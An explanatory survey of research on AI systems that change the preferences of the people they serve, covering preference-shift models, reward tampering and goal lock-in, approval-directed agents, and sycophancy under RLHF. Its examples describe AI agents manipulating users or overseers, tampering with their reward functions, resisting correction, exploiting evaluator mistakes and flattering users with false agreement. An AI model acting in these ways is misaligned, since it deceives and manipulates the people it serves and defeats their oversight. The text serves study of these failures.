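To compare the possible standards systematically, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice in which each action leads from one state of the world to another and a single reward function scores every step. They replace the single function with a family of functions R_θ, one for each cognitive state θ the person could be in, and actions can change θ as well as the world. A plan is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the most total reward when R_θ scores every step. If no plan is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, they call the situation normatively ambiguous.

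By their definition, a plan influences someone if her attitudes develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing.

In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired or makes her tired again. When she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When she is energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

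Over three steps, tired Diana gives a total of 30 to a plan of never nudging her and −300 to a plan of always nudging her. Energised Diana gives them −300 and 300. These numbers have the same pattern as the programmer's, since each plan is best by the attitudes it produces. Carroll and colleagues consider eight objectives the AI could have. For Diana, who starts out tired, they give the following scores over three steps:

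| Objective | How it scores a plan | Never nudge | Always nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her attitudes at each step judge that step | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | Her attitudes at the end judge every step | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Her attitudes at the start judge every step | 30 | −300 |
| Natural shifts reward | The attitudes she would have had without the AI judge each step | 30 | −300 |
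| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the AI may not influence her | 30 | ruled out |
| Myopic reward | Her current attitudes judge the next step alone | 10 | −100 |
| Privileged reward | Attitudes chosen by the designers judge every step | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her must rate the plan at least as highly as doing nothing | allowed | ruled out |

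Real-time reward and final reward both favour changing Diana. Final reward does so more readily, because it ignores what she thought along the way. It would favour a nudge by 100 to 10 even if the interaction lasted a single step, whereas real-time reward needs three steps to make up for her initial annoyance. Initial reward, the dated restriction, leaves her on the couch because she starts out tired. If she had started out energised, it would have favoured nudging her for ever, including whenever she was tired and asked the trainer to stop.

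Diana's case is mathematically identical to that of Bob, whom the AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, but some would say that Diana's energised self is her better self and that the trainer should nudge her, while others would call that paternalistic. An objective that depends only on the ratings has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so if the right answers differ, no such objective can be right about both. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics of a situation may not be enough to identify what an AI should do.

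### Which objectives change people and which hold them in place

They also prove a general result about real-time reward, for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and can change irreversibly from one to the other. If the AI can get a higher long-run average rating from the changed person than it could ever get from the unchanged one, then every best plan over a long enough period changes her.

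Initial reward removes this motive but gives the AI others. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI takes its standard from him. The AI then does best to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he recovers, to make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They doubt that updating the standard from time to time would be enough to prevent it, because when the designers asked Bob again, he would say he wanted more conspiracy theories.

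A version of the cooking game *Overcooked* shows both influence and lock-in. A person and a robot make soup together, and each dish needs three onions and one plate. The person cares about the score but also enjoys some tasks more than others, and doing a task makes him enjoy it more. At first he only enjoys delivering plates. A robot with the real-time objective has an incentive to block the plates until he gives up and starts on the onions, because there are three times as many onions to deliver and so more for him to enjoy. A robot with the initial objective has an incentive to keep him away from the onions. If he picked one up on his way past, the score would rise, but he might come to enjoy delivering onions and deliver fewer plates. The robot blocks him to prevent this, so he never finds out that he would have enjoyed delivering onions.

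An AI that judges outcomes by people's starting attitudes can still have a reason to change those attitudes. Derek's ambition, for example, can be fulfilled only by a life that makes him stop wanting it. As an unhappy poet he would rate each further step at −10, and an AI with the initial objective would ignore those ratings. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, which he would originally have rated at a perfect 0 but now rates at −5.

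Clickbait causes a similar problem. It gives readers a higher immediate reward than ordinary news, but they become disillusioned and enjoy everything less afterwards. An AI with the initial objective serves clickbait at every step, because it keeps using the preferences readers had before they became disillusioned. A myopic AI, which looks only one step ahead, also serves clickbait. An AI that maximizes real-time reward recommends news at nearly every step, because readers' later disappointment would lower its score. The same objective did very badly in Bob's case, but it leaves Derek alone.

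None of these standards works well in every example. The natural shifts objective uses the attitudes people would have developed on their own, so it allows more change than initial reward, but an AI pursuing it also makes Derek a poet. If the designers forbid influence altogether, the AI avoids these mistakes mostly by doing nothing.

### Counting every version of the person

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability", to permit influence without specifying which influence is legitimate. The AI may adopt a plan only if, in every cognitive state they could reach, the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. From the plans that remain, the AI chooses one that it could not improve for the person in one state without making it worse for them in another.

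This rules out iron for the programmer, since his present self would presumably rate it below being left alone. It may also rule out X. If the altered programmer cares only about iron and would rather the AI saved its resources, he can veto the production of X even though he never comes into existence. Unlike the dated restriction, which ignores merely possible attitudes, ParetoUD allows a veto based on any reachable attitude. An AI with more ways of changing people faces more vetoes, so a very capable AI could be allowed to do almost nothing. Kanwal and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice.

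Unanimity doesn't guarantee a good result either. Every version of Charlie prefers the plan that makes him anxious over doing nothing, so ParetoUD recommends that plan. Carroll and colleagues say this result is hard to assess.

They conclude that there is a trade-off between AI systems that add value only where nobody could object and systems whose designers make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having solved the problem. This offers some reassurance, but people can seldom choose what their friends will want in the future, whereas an AI might be able to.

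### Limiting change instead of choosing a standard

People in this model can object to being changed only by giving low ratings to the actions that would change them. Kanwal and Tran make such objections explicit by adding five "meta-preferences", which limit how an AI may alter someone while it pursues her well-being. The AI should not increase conflict among her immediate wants, goals, identity and values. She should endorse the whole course of events when she looks back on it. The AI should limit how much and how fast it changes her. It should not make the beliefs behind her preferences less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

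The requirement about beliefs can separate Bob from Diana, because conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate and exercise does no such thing to Diana's. The two cases were identical only because the ratings left this out. It doesn't help the programmer, who may know everything there is to know about iron. Nor does retrospective endorsement, since he will look back on the operation with approval. What protects him is the limit on change. Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences a person can be expected to have at each time t under the AI's policy, θ̄ₜ, with those she would have under some baseline policy, θ̄ₜ⁰, and require that the total distance between them stay within a budget B:

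$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d(\bar\theta_t, \bar\theta_t^{\,0}) \le B$$

The formula measures how much someone's attitudes change but not in which direction, so a budget small enough to save the programmer might also prevent an AI tutor from teaching a child to love mathematics. Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing a baseline that suits the setting, such as a human tutor. If the baseline were no intervention, an AI built in 1800 would have had very little room to change a slaveholder's mind. Kanwal and Tran admit that this baseline is inadequate when people's existing preferences are linked to addiction, discrimination or violence.

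Tomašev and colleagues model how lock-in could happen gradually, through an assistant that nobody designed to hold people in place. The assistant keeps a picture M of its user's values V. At each step it moves the picture a fraction λ of the way towards her current values, and its influence moves her a fraction α of the way back towards the picture. Meanwhile she learns from experience, which moves her a fraction w of the way towards E, the values that would serve her best in present conditions:

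$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda (V_t - M_t)$$

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha (M_t - V_t) + w (E_t - V_t)$$

The full model also includes random exploration and the influence of other people. Without those, one can work out from the two equations how far the user lags behind if conditions change at a steady rate v. Her distance from E settles at

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With no assistant, the lag would be v/w. If the assistant influences her as quickly as it updates its picture of her, the lag is 2v/w. If it influences her three times as quickly as it updates, the lag is 4v/w. Under the dated restriction, λ = 0, so the picture never changes and she falls further and further behind.

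The user may not notice, because people in this model trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of touch with current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and they recommend alignment that adapts as values change. Their argument applies where the new conditions call for better values. They say that they are not making ethical claims and that resisting social change can be morally necessary. If E moved towards approval of torture, as it might in Vallentyne's altered atmosphere, then under the same equations the slow assistant's user would be the last person corrupted into approving of it.

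## Agents that judge plans by the present approver

The dated restriction scores each plan as A(h₀, o_a), using the attitudes people had before the AI acted, but it doesn't specify how to build a machine that does this. An ordinary reward-seeking agent learns what people approve of by receiving their approval, and its actions affect what approval it will receive. Several researchers have therefore proposed agents that choose plans by how the present judge of outcomes rates them, rather than by the approval they will get. The present judge also rates any plan to change the judge.

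### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) distinguishes two problems. In the easy problem of wireheading, the judge is a piece of software. Suppose a robot tries to maximize the output of a utility function it contains. It can edit the function to output an enormous number whatever happens. Its designers could punish each kind of tampering they thought of, but the robot might keep getting smarter and find kinds they had missed.

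The robot doesn't need the list if it is redesigned to predict the future each plan would produce and score that future with its present function. If the function counts bridges, rewriting it produces no extra bridges, so the plan to rewrite it scores poorly. Let U₀ be the function the robot has now and U_a the one it would have after action a. The tampering robot maximises U_a(o_a), while the redesigned one maximises U₀(o_a). These are the scores A(h_a, o_a) and A(h₀, o_a), with a program in place of a person.

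In the hard problem, the judge is a person, so an agent that maximises her future approval has an incentive to deceive or manipulate her. Demski suggests that Christiano's approval-directed agents avoid this in a similar way, by having the person as she is now evaluate what the agent might do. She might be delighted with a plan to brainwash her after it had worked, but she would hate it if she considered it beforehand.

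| | The judge is a program | The judge is a person |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises the verdict it will receive | It edits the program | It manipulates the person |
| The present judge evaluates the plan | Editing scores badly | Manipulation scores badly |

The parallel is attractive, but engineers can put a program inside a robot's planning process, and they can't put a person there.

### Keeping the present reward function in charge

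Dewey proposed solving the easy problem with an observation-utility agent, an idea he credits to earlier work by Nick Hay. This agent applies a utility function directly to the record of its actions and observations instead of adding up rewards from outside. It has no reason to edit the function, but it can still fake the function's inputs. Demski points out that an agent that wants to observe a finished bridge could play a video of one in front of its camera. Designers can reduce this risk by applying the function to the agent's model of the world instead of the camera image. If the agent knows it is looking at a screen, its model won't contain a bridge.

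Dewey's value learners work in the same way but are uncertain which utility function is right. If x is a possible record of actions and observations, such an agent rates an action by

$$V(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid x)\, U(x)$$

The agent weighs each candidate function U by the probability that it is the right one, given x. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online commentary on Dewey's proposal, notes that an agent with well-behaved probabilities can't deliberately make a function more likely to be right, for example by looking for observations that favour an easily satisfied one.

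For example, suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that its user prefers tea, which is easier to make than coffee. It could ask a leading question to which every tea drinker and 80% of coffee drinkers would answer "tea". The user will then say "tea" with probability 0.9. The agent knows how leading the question was, however, so this answer raises its estimate only to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If he says "coffee", the estimate falls to 0. On average it stays where it was:

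$$0.9 \times \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.5$$

This protection disappears if the designers give the agent a starting goal and a crude rule for updating it, such as "people want whatever they last said they wanted". Asking the leading question would then make tea the agent's goal nine times out of ten. *Value learners & wireheading* warns that systems built from a starting function and update rules can develop in surprising directions, some much like wireheading.

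Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose reward function can change while they are running. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The designers want it to bring only diamonds to a goal area, and its reward at each step is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

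where each θ is either 1 or −1. At the start, the values wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects them. The agent can also flip either value by standing on a particular square. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both values to 1 and collects everything.

Everitt and colleagues diagram the agent's situation with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. The designers want the agent to use the chain that runs from the action to the position of the rocks and diamonds and then to the reward. Another chain runs from the action to the next reward function and then to the reward, without passing through the rocks and diamonds.

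In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent at time k scores all later states by the reward function it has at time k. If Sₜ is the state of the grid at time t, the agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θₖ) instead of R(Sₜ; θₜ). Later reward functions then have no direct effect on the total it maximises, so it no longer gains directly by tampering with them. The idea has been traced to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves.

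Today's action can still indirectly affect where the rocks end up, by changing tomorrow's reward function and therefore what the agent does tomorrow. The agent judges that result by today's reward function, so if it takes this effect into account, it wants its future self to keep its present goal. In the example, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. The design meant to prevent tampering thus leads this agent to lock in its own goal.

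Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if all its future actions would serve its present reward function, even though they may not. It expects to gain nothing from avoiding the user or standing on the special squares, so the user can correct it, and it gathers diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, so designers have to decide whether protection or correction matters more.

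These results rest on assumptions that fit a program better than a person. One is that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. As an exception, Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that might rewrite its own function to convince others that it will cooperate. When a person's attitudes replace the function, the assumption almost always fails, because people act on their attitudes. An AI that judges plans by the programmer's present attitudes gains nothing from making him *rate* X more highly, but it could gain from making him so keen on X that he works day and night to help produce it. The AI would have reason to do this unless he already objected to such a change strongly enough to outweigh the extra X.

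Another assumption is that a reward function judges only the state of the world, not what later reward functions should be. This assumption fails for people, who care about what they will come to want. The failure is useful here because it lets the programmer's present attitudes count against changing him.

An AI could also use the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to go straight to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would have told it to collect diamonds, so it collects diamonds. This lets the reward function change over time without letting the agent influence it. But the agent still has a reason to learn more about what the user wants, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might do so by forcefully interrogating the user.

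### Hibbard's visitors to the future

Hibbard's agent judges plans by the present approval of a whole population. It relies on a detailed model of the world, including the people in it, and asks simulated people from the present to rate each future it considers.

People in the present have to see a future before they can rate it, so the agent runs two copies of its model, one set in the present and one set in the future being rated. A simulated person in the present explores the future through an interactive display with sound, choosing where to look, until she gives it a rating from 0 to 1. The model involves chance, so the agent averages the ratings she might give, weighted by their probabilities. If she would give 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 0.3 with probability 0.4, the agent uses 0.6 as her rating.

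Hibbard calls the result a three-argument utility function. With his notation simplified, it is

$$u(m, x, f)$$

where m is the history from which the agent got its model, x is the time from which people judge, and f is the future they are judging. If x is the same as f, future people judge their own time, and the agent can gain by altering them. Hibbard sets x equal to m, so that people judge from a time before the agent could act. A separate system learns the model by observing people. It doesn't act on the world, so it can't shape the standard either.

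The simulated visit is short, so the visitor could miss a slow poison or a cruelty hidden where she didn't think to look. The agent would then have an incentive to choose futures that impress visitors. Using present people as judges removes the incentive to change them, but they can still approve by mistake.

To avoid lock-in, Hibbard wants the agent to learn a new model periodically and take people's values from it. The agent's definition requires this update, whether or not its present utility function favours the change.

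This brings back the longer chain that Everitt and colleagues identified. If the agent can foresee the update and cares how it will act afterwards, it has a motive to keep people's values from changing, or to change them to suit its present goal. The three-argument function doesn't remove this motive unless the agent also plans as if the update were not coming.

### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, that evaluates individual actions rather than whole futures. Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate the actions himself or be present when Arthur chooses.

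Hugh needs much less wisdom to judge an action than to judge a future. He might have to become wiser than anyone alive to decide whether a future lasting billions of years was good, but he can judge an action knowing only what Arthur knows. Christiano illustrates this with a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only has to decide which box is more likely to contain the diamond given Arthur's evidence, without finding out where it is. A few hours of imagined thought would often be enough, and Christiano expects this to change Hugh's values much less than the extreme reflection needed to judge a future.

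Christiano thinks some kinds of safe behaviour follow almost immediately from this design. An agent wondering whether to take its user's brain apart to learn more about his wishes can easily predict that he wouldn't approve. If the user wants the agent to shut down, it shuts down, even if it believes it could serve him better by staying on. Mistakes should also do less harm. If the user is apathetic and rates everything carelessly, the agent will behave carelessly, but it won't relentlessly pursue a distorted version of his values. It can also avoid lock-in, because the user can approve of changes to the agent's design or of a better overseer to replace him.

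Hugh still has to choose his ratings sensibly. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Arthur believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano says Hugh should either approve of crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, or penalize excessive caution only slightly. For example, if Hugh gave an unnecessary detour 0.995, the detour would have a slightly higher expected rating than crossing.

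The main drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both itself and Hugh, so the quality of its decisions depends on the less able of the two. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano would reduce this problem by letting the hypothetical Hugh use powerful computers and many assistants, or by having him judge small steps in Arthur's thinking instead of its final moves. Arthur could also help design a better overseer for its successor.

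Arthur needs a good understanding of language or mathematics to work out what Hugh would say. Christiano is less comfortable with a version that learns only from examples. In that version, Hugh sometimes enters a rating for an action, whether or not Arthur took it, and Arthur predicts the ratings he doesn't enter. If Arthur is clever enough, it will learn that the approval an action gets is whatever rating Hugh later enters. A commenter asked why Arthur wouldn't then show Hugh an argument that hacked his mind and made him enter the highest rating.

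Christiano replied that an action can affect the rating in two ways. It determines which action Hugh is rating, and it can change Hugh. A reward-maximiser counts both effects, but Arthur counts only which action it is. Christiano's example has an action X that causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, and another action, Y, which he always rates 0.1 higher than X. If Hugh would otherwise give X a rating of 0.5, his ratings are:

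| | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| If Arthur does Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| If Arthur does X | 0.7 | 0.8 |

An agent that maximises the rating it will receive compares 0.7 for doing X with 0.6 for doing Y, so it does X. Arthur instead makes one estimate of Hugh's condition and uses it to compare both actions. If Arthur thinks it will do X with probability p, it expects a rating of 0.5 + 0.2p for X and 0.6 + 0.2p for Y. It chooses Y because Y's expected rating is 0.1 higher whatever p is.

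This works because Hugh prefers Y in both rows. A more thorough change to his mind could reverse his preferences, as in the following illustrative numbers:

| | Rating of doing nothing | Rating of hacking Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after the hack | 0.2 | 1 |

A reward-maximiser compares a rating of 0.9 for doing nothing with 1 for hacking Hugh, so it hacks him. Arthur instead expects ratings of 0.9 − 0.7p for doing nothing and 0.1 + 0.9p for the hack, where p is the probability it assigns to hacking him. It therefore hacks him only if it thinks it is more likely than not to do so. Christiano accepted that this belief could be self-fulfilling, with Arthur killing Hugh and rewarding itself because it expects to. He thought it was hard to know what would happen in practice.

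The choice between X and iron had the same structure, since each plan was best according to the attitudes it produced. If Arthur learns from whatever ratings Hugh enters later, it is restricted to actual approval, but the restriction doesn't specify when that approval must be given. One of Christiano's remedies in effect specifies the time by defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action didn't happen. Christiano would also make each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. He thought the main remaining danger was that outsiders might displace Hugh and then approve of whatever had helped them do it.

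### A learned stand-in for the person

In March 2026, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tried to separate the idea of approval-directed agents from Christiano's proposed methods for training them, which Byrnes doesn't expect to work well. He addressed two problems that Demski had raised: how to trust a learned model of human evaluation, and how approval-directed agents could compete with agents that plan ahead.

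A person going about her day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. Byrnes estimates that an AI doing enough work to matter would need billions or trillions of evaluations. Its plans would also be expressed in terms of its own model of the world, which people may be unable to read. No human overseer could evaluate every plan, so the AI would have to use a learned stand-in, whose evaluations could differ from the overseer's.

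The dated restriction was supposed to tie the AI to people's actual attitudes. With a stand-in, the AI follows software's prediction of how someone would react to a plan she has never considered. Her verdict on the plan is therefore hypothetical, even if her attitudes are actual.

Training the stand-in on more examples won't necessarily make it reliable. Demski imagines showing a system many situations and telling it which ones involve building a bridge. The system could learn what bridge-building is, or it could learn to pick out "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building in my training data". The second interpretation always fits the labels at least as well as the first. No counterexample can rule it out, because people would have to label the same situation as both bridge-building and not bridge-building. Examples of approval would have the same problem. Demski suggests also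 asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything, but the AI would first have to describe its hypotheses in terms people can understand.

Byrnes also worries that this kind of oversight would make the AI less competent. An AI judged only on results can use ideas its overseer doesn't understand, but if an imitation of her judges every step of its thinking, her ignorance can hold it back. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer doesn't know what that means, so an accurate imitation of her doesn't either. If the imitation rejects whatever it doesn't understand, the AI can't do the research. If it approves on the basis of a simple description, the AI again gains by making the description attractive, whatever the plan is really like. Christiano hoped to give overseers AI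 assistants to help them keep up, but Byrnes expects systems trained that way to be too weak to play an important role.

Even a simulated judge may be open to influence. Demski describes an AI that tries to do what an ideal society would decide, though it can only estimate what that would be. The members of this society might realise that they belong to a thought experiment about the real world, and simulate that world to understand it better. Their simulation would contain a copy of the AI. If the copy could escape and take control of the society, the AI could make its own goal easy to satisfy without influencing any real person. Demski tentatively proposes that the AI ignore any effect its choices have on its estimate of its goal.

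### Pride in honesty

Byrnes thinks human pride shows that a capable mind can judge its plans by imagined approval. He describes a man who is proud of his honesty, partly because someone he greatly admires values honesty. The man would love his hero's praise, but he wouldn't want to get it by tricking the hero into thinking he was honest. The trick might work on the real hero, but when the man considers it, he imagines the hero being appalled by the plan itself. Byrnes suggests that the pleasure of imagining the hero's approval comes from an innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward.

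The hero doesn't have to be an expert in the admirer's work, or even exist. Byrnes mentions that a string theorist might take pride in acting in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, though neither could evaluate her ideas about string theory. She can use her own knowledge to decide which ideas are promising and use the imagined hero to judge her conduct. This seems to help with the competence problem, provided that she applies the hero's values to what she knows. A hero who knew no physics wouldn't notice that a calculation was misleading, but she would know and could imagine his disapproval. The approval of a judge with her knowledge and his values is closer to idealised approval than to anyone's actual approval.

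The man's behaviour also depends on what he thinks his hero values, and he may be wrong. A commenter asked what would correct imagined approval if it diverged from what is good. A living hero could tell the man that he had misunderstood. But if an AI relied on a living person to correct its picture of her, it could change its own future standard by influencing what she said.

Byrnes answered that he was offering a case study, not a plan for building safe AI. He said the Wright brothers learned from watching birds, but their aeroplane didn't look like a bird. He didn't know whether the analogy would lead to a solution to either of Demski's problems. The commenter also suspected that some people do good only because of limits such as their modest intelligence. If an AI's safety depended on similar limits, someone could copy its design and remove them. Byrnes agreed the comparison with humans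 needs many caveats, but thought some version of it holds.

### Plans that fool the evaluator

An AI that wants a high rating from its model of the present overseer might search for plans that the model overrates, whereas an honest person doesn't usually search for lies that an imagined hero would miss. Suppose the model wrongly gives top marks to one plan in a million. A search through a thousand plans has about a 0.1% chance of including such a mistake. A search through ten million is almost certain to include one, and the AI will choose it if no other plan scores as well. Using the present overseer's attitudes doesn't prevent this, because the mistake is in the prediction of her present verdict.

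AI safety researcher Alex Turner makes a more general objection to agents that aim for high evaluations. He contrasts an agent that cares how many diamonds a plan will produce with one that cares how highly an internal grader will score it, and he groups approval-directed agents with the second. Training the second agent to get high scores could also teach it about the grader, so that it thinks of plans such as studying how the grader works. The first agent would mostly think of plans for getting diamonds. It might overrate some of them by accident, but it wouldn't be trying to deceive itself. Turner compares this to an animal-welfare activist and a businessman, who think of different plans as well as judging plans differently.

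Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that both agents choose plans using a fallible model. The agent that cares about diamonds has to predict how many it will get, and it could choose a plan because of a wrong prediction. A grader that can think about a plan might notice that the plan would trick or replace it, and give the plan a low score. Shah therefore thought the danger depended on how often the grader would miss such tricks. He agreed that training could affect which plans an agent thinks of, but said that Turner then needed to explain how training would give an agent the right values. For example, a child whose parents want him to work hard might come to value difficulty instead, and take harder and harder courses while his marks get worse.

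Christiano had already considered that Arthur might exploit Hugh's mistakes. He suggested that Hugh's approval should also guide the steps in Arthur's thinking. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for actions that he would misjudge, so Arthur wouldn't carry one out. This would make Arthur more like the honest man, but it would require far more verdicts and make Arthur depend even more on the stand-in. Not every step can depend on approval, because Arthur has to do some computing to work out what Hugh would approve of. Christiano accepts that the lowest-level steps would just follow the program.

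Turner also doubts that trained agents will generally want reward. He thinks rewards shape what an agent wants during training, but the agent need not come to want reward itself. When a commenter raised this objection to the easy and hard problems, Demski agreed that reinforcement learning doesn't produce reward-seekers by definition. But he worried that feedback could never discourage an agent from seeking reward, because an accurate model of what produces the rewards predicts them at least as well as any other model. The commenter replied that an agent that came to care about diamonds before it knew about its training might never come to want reward. Demski doubted that the order of training matters so much in neural networks, though he thought it might matter more in reinforcement learning than in training language models.

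## Reward models learned from human ratings

Companies that train chatbots on human approval use a simpler design than Arthur. They ask people to compare answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from approval that people gave, so it is a practical test of restricting the goal to actual approval.

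### From choices to scores

A rater sees a prompt x and two answers to it, y and y′, and picks the one she likes better. After collecting many such choices, the developer looks for a function r that gives every answer a score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the usual way of doing this, which relies on the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, the chance that a rater picks y over y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

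$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Suppose 73% of raters pick answer 1 over answer 2, and 88% pick answer 2 over answer 3. Since σ(1) is about 0.73 and σ(2) is about 0.88, scores of 3, 2 and 0 fit these choices. The scores also predict that 95% of raters would pick answer 1 over answer 3, although nobody compared those two. Adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions.

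In practice, r is a neural network that takes the prompt and the answer as input. The developer trains it to maximize the probability of the recorded choices, and it can then score answers no rater has seen.

The score stands in for A(h, o), but it merges all the raters into a single approver, so a 73% majority counts the same whether every rater was wavering or 27% of them firmly disagreed. The outcome o is also only a piece of text, so a rater who likes some medical advice is judging how it reads, not what happens to the patient who follows it.

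### Training against the scores

The developer next trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Shapira and colleagues analyse the ideal result of this training. If the starting model gives answer y with probability π₀(y | x), the trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

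where β measures how strongly the training favours reward over staying close to the starting model.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters slightly prefer agreement, choosing it over a correction 55% of the time. Agreement then scores about 0.2 higher than correction. After training, the model agrees with the false belief about 41% of the time with β = 5 and about 93% of the time with β = 20. If raters had instead chosen the correction 55% of the time, the same training would have reduced agreement to about 8% with β = 5 and less than 1% with β = 20.

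Shapira and colleagues prove that the size of the shift also depends on how evenly the starting model's answers are split between agreeing and not agreeing with the false belief. If the model never agrees with the belief, there are no agreeing answers for training to make more common.

Developers can also use the reward model without training the chatbot further. The chatbot writes N answers, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling, and a larger N has much the same effect as a larger β.

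### Why a frozen reward model is a dated restriction

The reward model stays fixed once the developer stops collecting ratings. During training, the chatbot writes answers and software scores them without anyone reading them. Even if an answer would make any reader love iron, its score would still depend on the raters' earlier choices. Training therefore maximises an estimate of A(h₀, o), where h₀ is the raters' state when they made those choices, so changing people afterwards does not raise the chatbot's score.

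However, the date comes slightly too late, because raters choose after reading the answers, and their choices reflect whatever attitudes the answers left them with. If raters like an answer because its wording swayed them, their choices are still recorded as ordinary approval, and the reward model learns to give high scores to similar answers. Freezing removes the gain from influencing people later, but preserves the effects of any influence on the raters while they were working.

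A frozen reward model can also be badly wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. Suppose one answer in ten thousand is of an odd kind that raters never saw, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a 5 while ordinary answers get 0. The trained chatbot then gives such answers about 1.5% of the time with β = 1 and about 69% of the time with β = 2. Shapira and colleagues likewise warn that a few answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction in which stronger training moves a chatbot.

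*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) lists earlier cases of systems that exploited a flawed reward. In one, researchers fitted a reward model to upvotes on the question site Stack Exchange, and the chatbot they trained against it wrote longer answers of lower quality. Keeping β small limits such failures but also limits how much the chatbot can learn from the raters.

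Even with a frozen reward model, a chatbot can score well by telling raters what they like to hear or deceiving them about the quality of its work. Changing what people want should raise its score only if the developer keeps collecting ratings from people the chatbot has talked to. The evidence for these three behaviours varies a lot.

### Raters who like agreement

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, especially by agreeing with its user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy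 fell by as much as 27%. The assistants often accepted a user's misattribution of a famous poem, although they could name the right poet when asked.

The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested are long out of date, but the study also looked for a cause of sycophancy in the human ratings. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset released by Anthropic and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer raters had picked. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's probability of being picked by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

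A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers prepared a convincing answer that endorsed it and another that explained why it was wrong. Crowdworkers, who had no access to the internet, usually picked the explanation, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the explanation higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. When the truthful answer corrected the user without explaining why, the model scored the endorsement higher 95% of the time.

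In these cases the raters seem to have approved of some false answers because they couldn't tell that the answers were false. They weren't favoring answers that matched their own beliefs, since the misconceptions were other people's. A frozen reward model preserves their approval of false answers along with the rest of their ratings.

Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced other kinds. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

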